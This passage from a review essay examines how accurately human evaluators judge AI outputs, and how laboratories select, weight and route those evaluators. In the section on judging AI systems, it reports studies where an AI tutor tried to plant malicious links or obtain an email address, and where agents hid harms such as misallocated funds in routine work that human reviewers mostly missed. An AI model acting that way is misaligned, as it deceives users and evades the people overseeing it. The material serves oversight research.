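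The freelancers differed more in confidence than in accuracy. The researchers averaged the log-odds of the probabilities each person gave to the correct answers. Among those who saw only GPT-4's answer, someone one standard deviation below the mean typically gave the correct answer a probability of 68%, and someone one standard deviation above it gave 87%. Since these people hardly differed in how many questions they got right, much of this gap must come from how confident they were in their answers.

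Checking online didn't remove the overreliance. People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The same increase occurred in the second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. These people had time, access to sources and a reason to try, so diligence alone is unlikely to make someone good at catching a capable model's errors.

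Experience in medicine, law or invented languages did not predict how well people did either. This is a weak test of domain knowledge, because the analysis measured the effect of experience across all 48 questions together. Medical experience could have helped a lot on questions about surgery and still made little difference to the total score.

### Advice that helps when it is right

Xu and colleagues studied AI advice across a wider range of material and with a newer model. Their 1,886 questions covered expert knowledge, fact-finding, long texts, reasoning puzzles and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. Three to five people answered each question, and they could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them entirely. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

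Excluding one source that was too easy for the model, the model's answer was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority's on 49.9%. The human majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so human judgement could have added at most 8.9 points, even if someone had known exactly when to prefer it. In practice, choosing between the two answers based on each side's confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%.

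The researchers then looked for ways to help people with the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. One group of 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The table separates the questions by whether the model's most common answer was right.

| GPT-5-mini's answer | People without help | People shown its two likeliest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
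| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The first gain, of 17.4 points, is too large to be chance, but the second, of 5.3 points, could be. The gains differ by about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the evidence that help works better when the model is right is weaker than the two results make it seem. People took one of the suggestions 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they adjusted a little to the quality of the advice, but much less than they needed to.

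The suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by pointing to the relevant parts of a long text. They did the most harm on tedious questions, which a careful person could answer alone but where a wrong suggestion let people skip the work. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. How well people use advice may therefore depend on how hard the advice is to check, which varies between domains.

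In another version, GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, passed those it was unsure of to people and combined the results. This helped with questions that required looking up several facts, but it failed on all 17 test questions about deceptive behaviour. In one conversation, an AI tutor had tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a gardening lesson. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people could have answered all ten correctly without evaluating the tutor's behaviour.

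### Judging people and judging AI systems

In three of the nine sources, people judged whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. The human majority was correct for 83% of the conversations with AI tutors in Hidden Agenda and 73% of those in Web of Lies, where an assistant might be promoting a false answer. In SHADE-Arena, which contains records of AI agents doing tasks such as booking travel or managing accounts, the majority was correct for only 42%. All three used the same kind of people and question, but accuracy differed by about 41 points between Hidden Agenda and SHADE-Arena.

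About two thirds of the SHADE-Arena records contained harmful behaviour, so calling every record suspicious would have scored about 67%. The human majority must have missed many of the harmful records. If it correctly cleared four fifths of the harmless ones, it flagged only about a quarter of the harmful ones.

Xu and colleagues read the cases where people and the model disagreed. In SHADE-Arena, people caught behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, such as manipulating social media. They missed harm hidden in routine work, such as allocating the wrong amount of money, which a reviewer could find only by comparing each action with the instructions. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed when a tutor was trying to get a researcher's email address but missed suspicious links that looked like teaching materials.

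People presumably learned to recognise fraud and manipulation by dealing with other people. These examples suggest that the skill carries over to AI systems when they misbehave in a recognisably human way, and much less when the harm looks like ordinary work. This is the researchers' interpretation of a small number of disagreements. A proper test would give the same evaluators matching sets of human and AI work, with known errors in both, and check whether those who did best on one also did best on the other.

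The results for programmers fit this account. Proficiency in Python, which people can acquire without using an AI agent, was linked to catching the agent's errors, but experience with agents was not. The study didn't compare the agent's code with code written by people, so it can't show whether an agent's errors are harder to find than a colleague's.

### Experts checking an AI judge

Evaluators may also have to check another AI's judgements. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) presents a system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten of these qualities. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had altered some of the system's scores by at least two points. They warned participants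 that the system could be wrong but didn't mention the alterations.

The experts showed some ability to detect the altered scores, measured at 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that for a randomly picked pair of one altered and one correct score, the experts' ratings would show less agreement with the altered one about 77% of the time. It doesn't mean that they caught 77% of the errors, because someone can agree less with a wrong score and still accept it.

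The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the system's scores. But the calculation left out the altered scores, so it only shows how the advice helped when nobody had tampered with it. The answer key also came from a researcher who had read the AI's comments as well as the experts' ratings. If those comments influenced the key, experts who moved their ratings towards the AI's scores would look more accurate even where the AI was wrong.

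The experts differed considerably before they saw any advice. Their average errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.00 points, but these were measured against the group's consensus, so they reflect agreement with the group rather than accuracy.

The videos covered physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. Dong and colleagues excluded altered scores that could be recognised only with knowledge from outside the video, as well as those on which the experts had no clear consensus. These exclusions make the answer key more dependable, but they also remove the errors that a biologist would be more likely to catch than a physicist. As a result, the experts' skill would probably seem to carry over between subjects better than it does in ordinary work.

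### The same judges in several domains

Several of these studies gave the same people material from more than one domain. The last column of the table shows the correlation researchers could expect to observe if the true correlation were 0.6, under the assumptions of the earlier worked example.

| Study | People | Domains for each person | Judgements per domain | How a true correlation of 0.6 would appear |
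|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 | 4 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | 106 | 4 | about 12 | 0.17 |
| Xu and colleagues | 420 | probably several | about 2 | 0.03 |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 | 4 | 30 | not applicable |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | 1 | 2 silent defects | not applicable |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 68 | 1 | about 7 consultancies | not applicable |

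The figures of 12 and 2 assume that the questions were spread evenly. Xu and colleagues gave each person about 18 questions in random order and changed the instructions to suit the source, so most people probably answered questions from several sources. They report accuracy for each source but not for each person. If each person answered about two questions per source, even 420 people would be too few to detect a correlation of 0.03.

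Dong and colleagues collected enough ratings per subject and released them without the experts' names, but they had only 12 experts. With so few, a correlation of 0.6 between the experts' scores in two subjects would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.87.

The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues is the most promising. Even a correlation as small as 0.17 would be detectable with 106 people if averaged over the six pairs of domains. The published totals already suggest that people who could see GPT-4's answer differed little in general skill. If they had differed as much as in the worked example, their scores over all 48 questions would have had a standard deviation of about 8 points. The observed standard deviations were 4 and 6 points.

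The ten people who worked without GPT-4's answer provide better evidence that accuracy can carry over from one subject to another. Someone who had mastered one of the four subjects and guessed at the other three would score about 62%. The two best people scored 88% and 90%, so they must have done well in most or all of the subjects, one of which was an invented language that few people have heard of. Domain knowledge is an unlikely explanation. They may have been unusually diligent or good at finding and weighing sources.

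To test whether a model could learn from what these two people did, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 72 records of the pair's online research. On new questions, it did no better than when they asked it directly for the answer. This doesn't show which explanation is right, since a model might not learn a good method from 72 examples. The pair were also answering questions themselves, and nobody tested whether they would have done as well after reading a persuasive wrong answer.

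## Statistical models of evaluator skill

When several people judge the same answer, a laboratory has to combine their judgements into one. Any method for doing this relies on a guess about how accurate each person will be on that answer, usually based on their work on other answers. Every method therefore makes an explicit or implicit assumption about how far accuracy carries over from one answer to another.

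### What a vote takes for granted

A majority vote treats every response as independent and equally good, whoever gave it, as Jin, Carman and colleagues note in *Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2018). A weighted vote gives more influence to people with better records. If people make their mistakes independently, and right and wrong answers are equally common, the best weight is:

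*weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, someone who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and someone who guesses at random gets 0.

In the opening example, Ana was 90% accurate in medicine and 60% in law, while Ben and Cleo were 70% accurate in both. If votes are weighted by the medical scores, Ana's vote has a weight of 2.20 and Ben's and Cleo's have a combined weight of 1.69, so the group's answer is always Ana's.

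| How the laboratory combines the three answers | Accuracy in medicine | Accuracy in law |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.8% | 74.2% |
| Weights from medical scores | 90% | 60% |
| Separate weights for each domain | 90% | 74.2% |

The medical weights gain three points in medicine and lose 14 in law. A majority vote is safer for a laboratory that doesn't know whether Ana's skill carries over, but it makes less use of her skill in medicine.

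### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The weights above require known accuracies. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate these accuracies from the labels alone. They studied patient records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. Huang and colleagues based their scores for preference annotators on the same model.

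The model describes each evaluator with a confusion matrix, a table showing how often they give each label for each possible true label. For an evaluator who marks answers as good or bad, the table has one row for answers that are really bad and one for answers that are really good.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each label the same five answers good or bad, and nobody knows which are actually bad. The algorithm starts by setting the probability that each answer is bad to the share of people who labeled it bad.

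| Answer | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Starting probability of "bad" | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | bad | bad | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | bad | bad | good | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 3 | good | good | good | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 | good | good | bad | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 5 | bad | good | good | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The first step estimates the confusion matrices. The starting probabilities that each answer is bad add up to 2.33, so the algorithm counts 2.33 bad answers and 2.67 good ones. Ana said "bad" to answers 1, 2 and 5, whose probabilities add up to 2.00, so these three count as 2.00 bad answers and 1.00 good answer. Ana's estimated rate of catching bad answers is 2.00 / 2.33 = 86%, and the estimated rate of wrongly rejecting good ones is 1.00 / 2.67 = 37.5%.

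| Evaluator | Bad answers marked "bad" | Good answers marked "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 86% | 37.5% |
| Ben | 71% | 12.5% |
| Cleo | 57% | 25% |

The second step uses these rates to update the probability for each answer. Ana and Ben marked answer 2 as bad and Cleo marked it as good. The algorithm multiplies the overall share of bad answers (2.33 / 5 = 0.467) by the chance of each person's label if the answer is bad, then does the same for a good answer:

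*if bad: 0.467 × 0.86 × 0.71 × 0.43 = 0.122*

*if good: 0.533 × 0.375 × 0.125 × 0.75 = 0.019*

The new probability that answer 2 is bad is 0.122 / (0.122 + 0.019) = 0.87, up from 0.67. The algorithm then repeats the first step with the new probabilities. Ben's estimated rate of catching bad answers rises to 81% and Cleo's falls to 48%, because Cleo disagreed with the other two on answers whose quality now looks more certain.

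After many rounds, the algorithm labels answers 1 and 2 bad and the rest good, as a majority vote would. By these labels, Ben is right on all five answers, Ana on four and Cleo on three, but five answers are far too few to show that Ben is perfect. With more data, the algorithm can overrule a majority when the evaluators in the minority have much better estimated records.

### The same error rates everywhere

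The model applies the same confusion matrix to every answer Ana judges. Even if the five answers were a mix of medicine and law, she would have one rate for catching bad answers and one for wrongly rejecting good ones. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2013) explicitly states this assumption for a simpler model with one accuracy per person, where a worker's chance of error doesn't depend on the task and all tasks are equally hard.

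Karger and colleagues were designing for marketplaces where a requester may never see the same worker again, so the assumption had to hold only within one batch of similar tasks. If a laboratory keeps evaluators for months and moves them between domains, the assumption has to hold over that whole period and across those domains.

Their results do help with planning for a general fall in accuracy. If all evaluators have the same accuracy *p*, the number of judgements needed per item to reach a given error rate is roughly proportional to 1 / (2*p* − 1)². When accuracy drops from 70% to 60%, each item needs about four times as many judgements, and at 50% no number of judgements is enough.

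### The same ranking everywhere

*A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright, 2016) makes the weaker assumption that people's accuracy can change from task to task but their ranking stays the same. Suppose Ana is 90% accurate in medicine, and Ben is 70% accurate in both medicine and law. Under this model, Ana's accuracy could fall to 72% in law but not to 60%, because she would then rank below Ben.

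This model allows for hard and easy domains. Shah and colleagues prove that, compared with a model that gives each person one fixed accuracy, the extra data it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. Their proof gives less weight to mistakes on hard questions, and they know of no efficient way to compute the estimate it relies on. Their practical substitute ranks workers on half of the questions and takes a majority vote among the best workers on the other half. In simulations with only a few good workers, it made far fewer errors than a leading method based on Dawid and Skene's model.

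Mandal, Kong and colleagues (2023) report in *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* that the method performed very poorly on their real datasets. They attribute this to its many parameters and leave it out of their comparisons.

It is still a strong assumption that evaluators keep the same ranking when they change domains. A laboratory that adopts this model assumes that rank order carries over, which is the question under study.

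### Matching types of people to types of task

Kim, Lee and Chung (2021), in *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing*, drop the assumption that workers rank the same on every task. In their model, each worker and each task has a type, and a worker's accuracy depends on the combination of the two. In one of their examples, a worker labelling pictures of athletes may know little about baseball but still do well on footballers.

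Kim and colleagues' method first groups workers whose answers follow similar patterns. When the types of task are roughly known, it then measures how strongly each group's answers lean one way on each type, and uses only the answers from groups that seem knowledgeable. They tested it with Mechanical Turk workers, who labelled pictures from four sports and four film genres. Workers' accuracy varied widely with the type of picture, and the method labelled the pictures more accurately than leading methods, most of which assume a fixed ranking of workers. This is direct evidence against giving each person a single score, even across sports, which are much more alike than medicine and law.

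Mandal and colleagues divide the tasks, but not the workers, into two groups. For every pair of tasks, their method counts how many workers gave both the same label and how many gave them different labels. Most workers label easy tasks correctly, so their answers to any two easy tasks are mostly the same or mostly opposite. Answers to hard tasks are closer to random and show less of a pattern. The principal eigenvector of the matrix of these comparisons gives one number per task. The method puts tasks whose numbers have an above-average absolute value in one group and the rest in the other, then scores each worker separately on each group.

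The table shows the share of wrong labels in two real datasets under three existing methods for estimating workers' scores. One dataset is the bird photographs that Burrell and Schoenebeck also analysed. The other has 1,000 tasks from research on search engines, labelled by ten people.

| Method | Birds, one score per person | Birds, two scores | Search, one score per person | Search, two scores |
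|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of eigenvectors | 27.8% | 11.1% | 68.8% | 40.9% |
| Triangular estimation | 17.6% | 13.0% | 67.3% | 30.6% |
| Gradient descent | 25.9% | 13.0% | 30.8% | 40.8% |

Using two separate scores instead of one reduced errors in five of the six comparisons. On the birds, it corrected the labels of between five and 18 of the 108 photographs. A majority vote, which uses no scores, was wrong on 24.1% of the birds and 33.7% of the search tasks. On the search tasks, two of the single-score methods were much worse than the majority vote and worse than tossing a coin. The lowest error rate on those tasks was barely lower with two scores (30.6%) than with one (30.8%). The paper lists the change in the bottom right of the table as zero, but its error rates show a rise of ten percentage points.

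Mandal and colleagues also report large gains on pictures of dogs and ducks. Most workers had labelled only some of the pictures, so the researchers simulated the missing labels. They used the correct answers to split the pictures into easy and hard halves, then simulated each worker's missing labels from that worker's accuracy on each half. This built two types of task into the data, so the gains are weak evidence that real tasks divide in this way.

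They also tried a related algorithm by Kim and colleagues, which divides people into types. With two types, its error was 24.8% on the birds and 48.9% on the search tasks, no better than a majority vote on either. With four types, its error rose to 40.3% on the birds but fell to 38.2% on the search tasks. It beat the other methods only on the ducks. The algorithm was designed for data with distinct subjects, such as different sports, and none of these datasets had them, but the results suggest that dividing people into types can increase error when the types don't fit the data.

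Difficulty is also different from subject. A laboratory usually knows whether an answer is about medicine or law, so it can skip the clustering and keep a separate score for each domain, but each score is then based on much less data.

### Sharing a record between tasks

Transfer models try to solve this shortage by using a person's record on one task to improve the estimate for another. Jung and Lease used matrix factorization to estimate accuracy this way, and Sun and colleagues used estimated correlations between domains to choose workers. *A Correlated Worker Model for Grouped, Imbalanced and Multitask Data* (Nguyen, Wallace and Lease, 2016) applies the same approach to the confusion matrix.

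One model estimates how often each person catches positive items and how often they raise false alarms on each task. It treats the four rates for two tasks as draws from a joint normal distribution, after a transformation that keeps the rates between 0 and 1, and estimates their correlations from the data. When someone has few labels on the second task, their estimated rates for that task depend more on their record on the first task and on the group's average.

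One statistical model of evaluator skill was tested on Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify pictures of galaxies. In one test, the model used labels on whether a galaxy was smooth or disk-shaped to help estimate volunteers' skill at telling whether a disk was edge-on. In another, it used labels on whether a galaxy had a central bar to help estimate their skill at spotting spiral arms.

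Merging the labels from both tasks as if they were one task gave much worse estimates than ignoring the first task. The transfer model did better than ignoring the first task, but only when labels on the second were scarce, and the improvement was sometimes modest. Both tasks used the same kind of picture, and skill on them was positively correlated overall, but the researchers were surprised by how many people did well on one and badly on the other.

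Nguyen and colleagues then simulated volunteers with different degrees of carry-over. At the lowest setting, a correlation of 0.36 for the rate of catching positives, the transfer model did no better than using the second task alone. Its advantage grew as they raised the correlation to about 0.9, the highest setting.

A group's average accuracy may be more useful than correlations for estimating an evaluator's skill. In a second project, 576 volunteers and experts screened medical papers for reports of randomised trials. The model outperformed the others mainly because it used the average for novices or for experts when it had little data on someone. Modelling the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy improved the results only slightly more. A laboratory could use averages for people with the same qualifications, such as taking the average for dermatologists as its initial estimate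 for each new dermatologist.

### Shrinking a track record

A laboratory can apply the same idea without special software by moving each person's score towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose its evaluators average 0.70 in both medicine and law, with a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.08 in each. A new evaluator, Dev, scores 0.85 on a 25-item medical test. Such a test has a reliability of 0.43, so on average 43% of a person's lead is real and the rest is luck:

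*estimate in the same domain = average + reliability × (score − average)*

For Dev, this gives 0.70 + 0.43 × 0.15 = 0.765. To predict accuracy in law, the laboratory also multiplies the lead by the cross-domain correlation:

*estimate in a new domain = new average + correlation × reliability × (score − old average)*

With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.43 × 0.15 = 0.73. If legal answers were harder and evaluators averaged 0.60 on them, the estimate would be 0.63. If the spread of true accuracy also differed, the laboratory would multiply the lead by the new standard deviation divided by the old one.

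| What the laboratory is estimating | Best estimate | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Dev's accuracy in either domain, before any test | 0.70 | 0.080 |
| Dev's accuracy in medicine, after the medical test | 0.765 | 0.060 |
| Dev's accuracy in law, after the medical test | 0.73 | 0.076 |

As the last column shows, the laboratory has learned little about Dev's legal work. With these figures, 25 medical questions are as informative about someone's accuracy in law as four legal questions. Even an unlimited number of medical questions would be only as informative as about 11 legal questions, because the correlation is only 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8, the equivalent would be about 58 legal questions.

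Shrinkage can also change which evaluator ranks highest. Someone who scores 0.80 on 200 medical items has an estimated accuracy of 0.786, because a test of that length has a reliability of 0.86. This person's estimated accuracy is higher than Dev's, despite the lower raw score.

If Dev then takes a 25-item legal test and scores 0.60, the laboratory can combine the two results. The best estimate for law gives the legal score about three times the weight of the medical one:

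*0.70 + 0.13 × (0.85 − 0.70) + 0.40 × (0.60 − 0.70) = 0.68*

The legal score alone would have given 0.66. All of these estimates depend on a correlation that the laboratory has to measure or guess. If it assumes a correlation of 1, as the single-score models in effect do, it estimates 0.765 for Dev in law, and if it assumes 0, it ignores the medical test.

### Shared mistakes and thin records

Besides stable error rates, Dawid and Skene's model assumes that once the true answer is fixed, one person's label gives no information about another's (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024). Shared mistakes violate this assumption, and the algorithm counts them as evidence of accuracy.

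Suppose Cleo was right about all five answers in the worked example. Then Ben was right about three and Ana about two. The labels haven't changed, so the algorithm still rates Ben as perfect and Cleo as the worst of the three. More labels of the same kind would only increase its confidence in these ratings.

Labels alone can't show whether a group of evaluators is right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time. Shah and colleagues point out that if every correct answer were reversed, and everyone's accuracy along with it, the labels would look the same. Researchers therefore assume that people tend to answer correctly, and Shah and colleagues assume this for every worker on every question. Karger and colleagues suggest another way to justify the assumption, which is to define the truth as whatever most of the crowd believes, though the scores then measure agreement with the crowd.

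The assumption is risky when an AI system makes persuasive errors. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges with mainstream views usually sided with the consultant even when the consultant was wrong. A model fitted only to those judgements would have treated the wrong answers as true and underestimated the skill of the judges who rejected them. Gold questions prevent this if their answers come from an independent source and the questions include the kinds of error that fool most people.

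The other weakness is a lack of data. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the number of labels needed grows with the number of annotators multiplied by the square of the number of possible labels. With two possible labels, each person has two error rates to estimate. With a six-grade scale like the one NVIDIA's annotators used, each person has 30, and estimating them separately for four domains would bring this to 120.

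Few people supply enough labels to estimate their skill precisely. In the medical screening project, 91% of the workers provided fewer than the average of 603 labels, and under 5% of the papers were relevant. Someone with 603 labels would have seen at most about 30 relevant papers, so an estimate of how often they catch one would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. *Active Learning for Crowdsourcing Using Knowledge Transfer* likewise notes that estimating people's skill separately for each task takes many labels, but a typical budget pays each person for only a few.

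To measure one evaluator's accuracy in a single domain to within five percentage points, a laboratory needs about 320 items with known answers, assuming the evaluator is right about 70% of the time. Measuring the same person's accuracy that precisely in each of four domains takes nearly 1,300 items.

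## Selecting, assigning and weighting human supervisors

Testing every evaluator on 1,300 items would be slow and expensive, and published accounts of how laboratories choose evaluators describe much less testing. Some laboratories give a short test, others check degrees and work experience, and in 2022 Anthropic mostly looked at how well people wrote. Each method assumes that success at one thing predicts accuracy at judging AI outputs.

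### Two approaches from 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for its InstructGPT project. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Applicants also wrote replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers graded out of seven, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for 75% agreement and an average writing grade of six, but treated these as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively.

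OpenAI's screening focused on sensitive content, but the contractors then judged stories, summaries, brainstorming and factual answers, so OpenAI was relying on one general test for work in many domains. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened contractors. High agreement evidently didn't depend on screening, but this doesn't show that screening failed, because the screened contractors may have noticed more problems and so had more to disagree about.

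Anthropic selected people by their writing rather than filtering them by agreement. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company's researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses better. They reviewed the conversations of roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset, although so few workers had produced most of the data.

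When the researchers later compared about 320 of the workers' choices with their own, they agreed only about 63% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Workers also often preferred responses with broken web links. Checking a link takes no special knowledge, so workers' skill at writing did not guarantee diligent checking, although the researchers hadn't expected them to do much checking.

A 63% match would be poor if the workers' ratings were meant to extend the researchers' own judgement, as those of OpenAI's contractors were. But Coyne classifies Anthropic's ratings as independent evidence, in which case some of the mismatches could be the researchers' mistakes.

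### Credentials and tests in 2025 and 2026

Specialist benchmarks now often match evaluators to subjects. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. OpenAI recruited experts with at least four years' experience, who had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Graders compared work only from their own occupation and took over an hour per comparison. They agreed with one another 71% of the time. If one piece of work in each pair was really better, and equally accurate graders made independent mistakes, that agreement rate would correspond to an accuracy of about 82%.

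*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) describes hiring experts for each of 30 academic subjects at $250 an hour. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce language-modelling research, required its 30 specialists to meet two of three conditions: a doctorate or several publications, recent first-author papers at leading venues, and experience as a reviewer or a comparable research record. Such credentials show that someone knows the subject, but they are weaker evidence that the person can spot an AI's mistakes in it, since professionals are often skilled at only some parts of their job.

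Other projects assess annotators through the work itself. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) gave crowd workers an English test that mirrored their later task of checking summaries. Hidden questions with known answers then made up 5–10% of each batch, and any batch in which a worker failed them was rejected. *XToM* (2025) combined language certificates with a 20-item trial, used both to assess annotators and to correct their typical errors. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese preference data, assigned requests to its 29 annotators according to their expertise and past performance.

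A project can also redesign the job so that it requires less specialist knowledge. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), 11 clinicians, eight of them in general internal medicine, checked medical tasks for AI agents. A certified subspecialist had already answered the clinical question behind each task. The clinicians only had to check that the task and its marking scheme reflected that answer, made clinical sense and introduced no danger to patients. A clinician could do much of this outside their own specialty, as when a cardiologist checks a dermatology task.

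Readers often can't tell how carefully a project prepared its evaluators. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers described annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks but their training for only 18.7%. They gave less detail when people evaluated models than when people built datasets. A language model extracted this information and matched human-checked answers about 80% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

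### Where the weights come from

After choosing its evaluators, a laboratory has to combine their judgements. The weight ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an AI's answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and Ana judges correctly with probability *p* in either case. If she calls it right, the odds that it is right are *p* to 1 − *p*. If Ben, whose accuracy is *q*, independently calls it wrong, those odds are multiplied by (1 − *q*) / *q*. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

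*log-odds that the answer is right = total weight of "right" votes − total weight of "wrong" votes*

*weight of each vote = ln(p / (1 − p)), using that person's own accuracy*

The panel should call the answer right when the total is above zero. This rule selects the more probable verdict, so no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average under the same assumptions.

In the earlier example, giving Ana's vote its medical weight of 2.20 let her decide every legal question, so the panel was only 60% accurate. She is right on 60% of legal answers, so her correct weight there is 0.41, against 0.85 each for Ben and Cleo, who are right on 70%. With these weights, no one can outvote the other two, and the panel follows the majority, just as it would with equal weights. Its accuracy is the chance that at least two of the three are right:

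*all three: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294*

*Ana and one other: 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.252*

*Ben and Cleo only: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196*

*total: 0.742*

Ana should outvote Ben and Cleo only if her legal accuracy is above 84.5%, where her weight exceeds their combined weight of 1.69, so the laboratory doesn't need to know her accuracy precisely. Suppose it thinks she is either 90% accurate in law, as in medicine, or 60%. It should then let her decide alone only if it is at least 82% sure of the higher figure.

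Shrinking Ana's score towards the average leads to the same conclusion. If evaluators average 70% in law and the cross-domain correlation is 0.5, even a perfectly measured 90% in medicine predicts only 80% in law. Her weight would then be 1.39, and the majority would still decide. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.72 for her vote to outweigh the majority's.

Equal weights do much worse when only one person has the necessary knowledge. Suppose a panel has one dermatologist who is 85% accurate on skin questions and four lay people who are 55% accurate. With the correct weights, the dermatologist's vote decides the answer, so the panel is right 85% of the time, compared with 70% under a simple majority vote. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) likewise warns that majority voting can fail when only a few highly accurate workers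 know the answer. This is another reason to shrink specialists' scores towards the average for their specialty.

The simple formula also assumes that evaluators are equally accurate on good and bad outputs. For the strict evaluator described earlier, who rejects 84% of bad outputs and 50% of good ones, a rejection has a weight of ln(0.84 / 0.50) = 0.52 and an acceptance has a weight of ln(0.50 / 0.16) = 1.14. An acceptance is more informative because this evaluator rejects so many outputs.

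### Sending each question to the right person

Weighting helps after several people have judged the same item. If a laboratory can afford only one judgement per item, it has to decide whom to ask. Daniels-Koch and Freedman studied this choice in the simulation described at the start, where asking the best-placed teacher greatly improved a walking robot's score. Their simulated teachers compared two short clips of a robot's behaviour, with this probability of preferring the first:

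*P(prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r₁ − r₂)))*

Here *r₁* and *r₂* are the true values of the clips, and β measures how dependable the teacher is, with 0 meaning that the teacher chooses at random. Rearranging the formula gives ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β × (*r₁* − *r₂*), so when the first clip is better, this product is the weight of the teacher's vote. Daniels-Koch and Freedman made β depend on the clips as well as the teacher. Each of four teachers had a speciality where β was highest, and β fell along a bell curve with distance from it.

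This creates pairs that nobody can judge well, because the two clips fall in different teachers' specialities. A laboratory would face a similar problem if it asked whether a medical answer was better than a legal one. Daniels-Koch and Freedman therefore also varied how the program picked pairs. It could choose clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, clips that resembled each other, or a mixture.

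| Teacher asked | Pairs shown | Pole-balancing score | Walking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | Models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Mixture | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs. Asking the most expert teacher clearly helped the walking robot, but with so few runs, the gain in pole-balancing could be chance, as could the differences between the ways of picking pairs. The table shows how well the robots performed by the true reward, which is only indirect evidence of how closely the reward model matched it. Poor performance under random teachers suggests that the model had learned the wrong reward.

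A laboratory would have to estimate each person's β for every kind of question, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman's early attempts suggest would be hard.

Later research found that the most accurate teacher is not always the most useful one. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a perfect teacher always picks the better of two options, however small the gap between them. A less accurate teacher makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so the frequency of mistakes reveals its size. A teacher with a β of 1 picks the better option 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time when it is 2. In simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 teachers, the best strategy was to ask accurate teachers first, to learn which features people liked, and less accurate ones later, to learn how much they liked them.

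This works only if people's mistakes are random and more common when the options are close in quality. If a lay person prefers a dangerous medical answer because it reads well, we can't infer from the mistake how dangerous the answer is.

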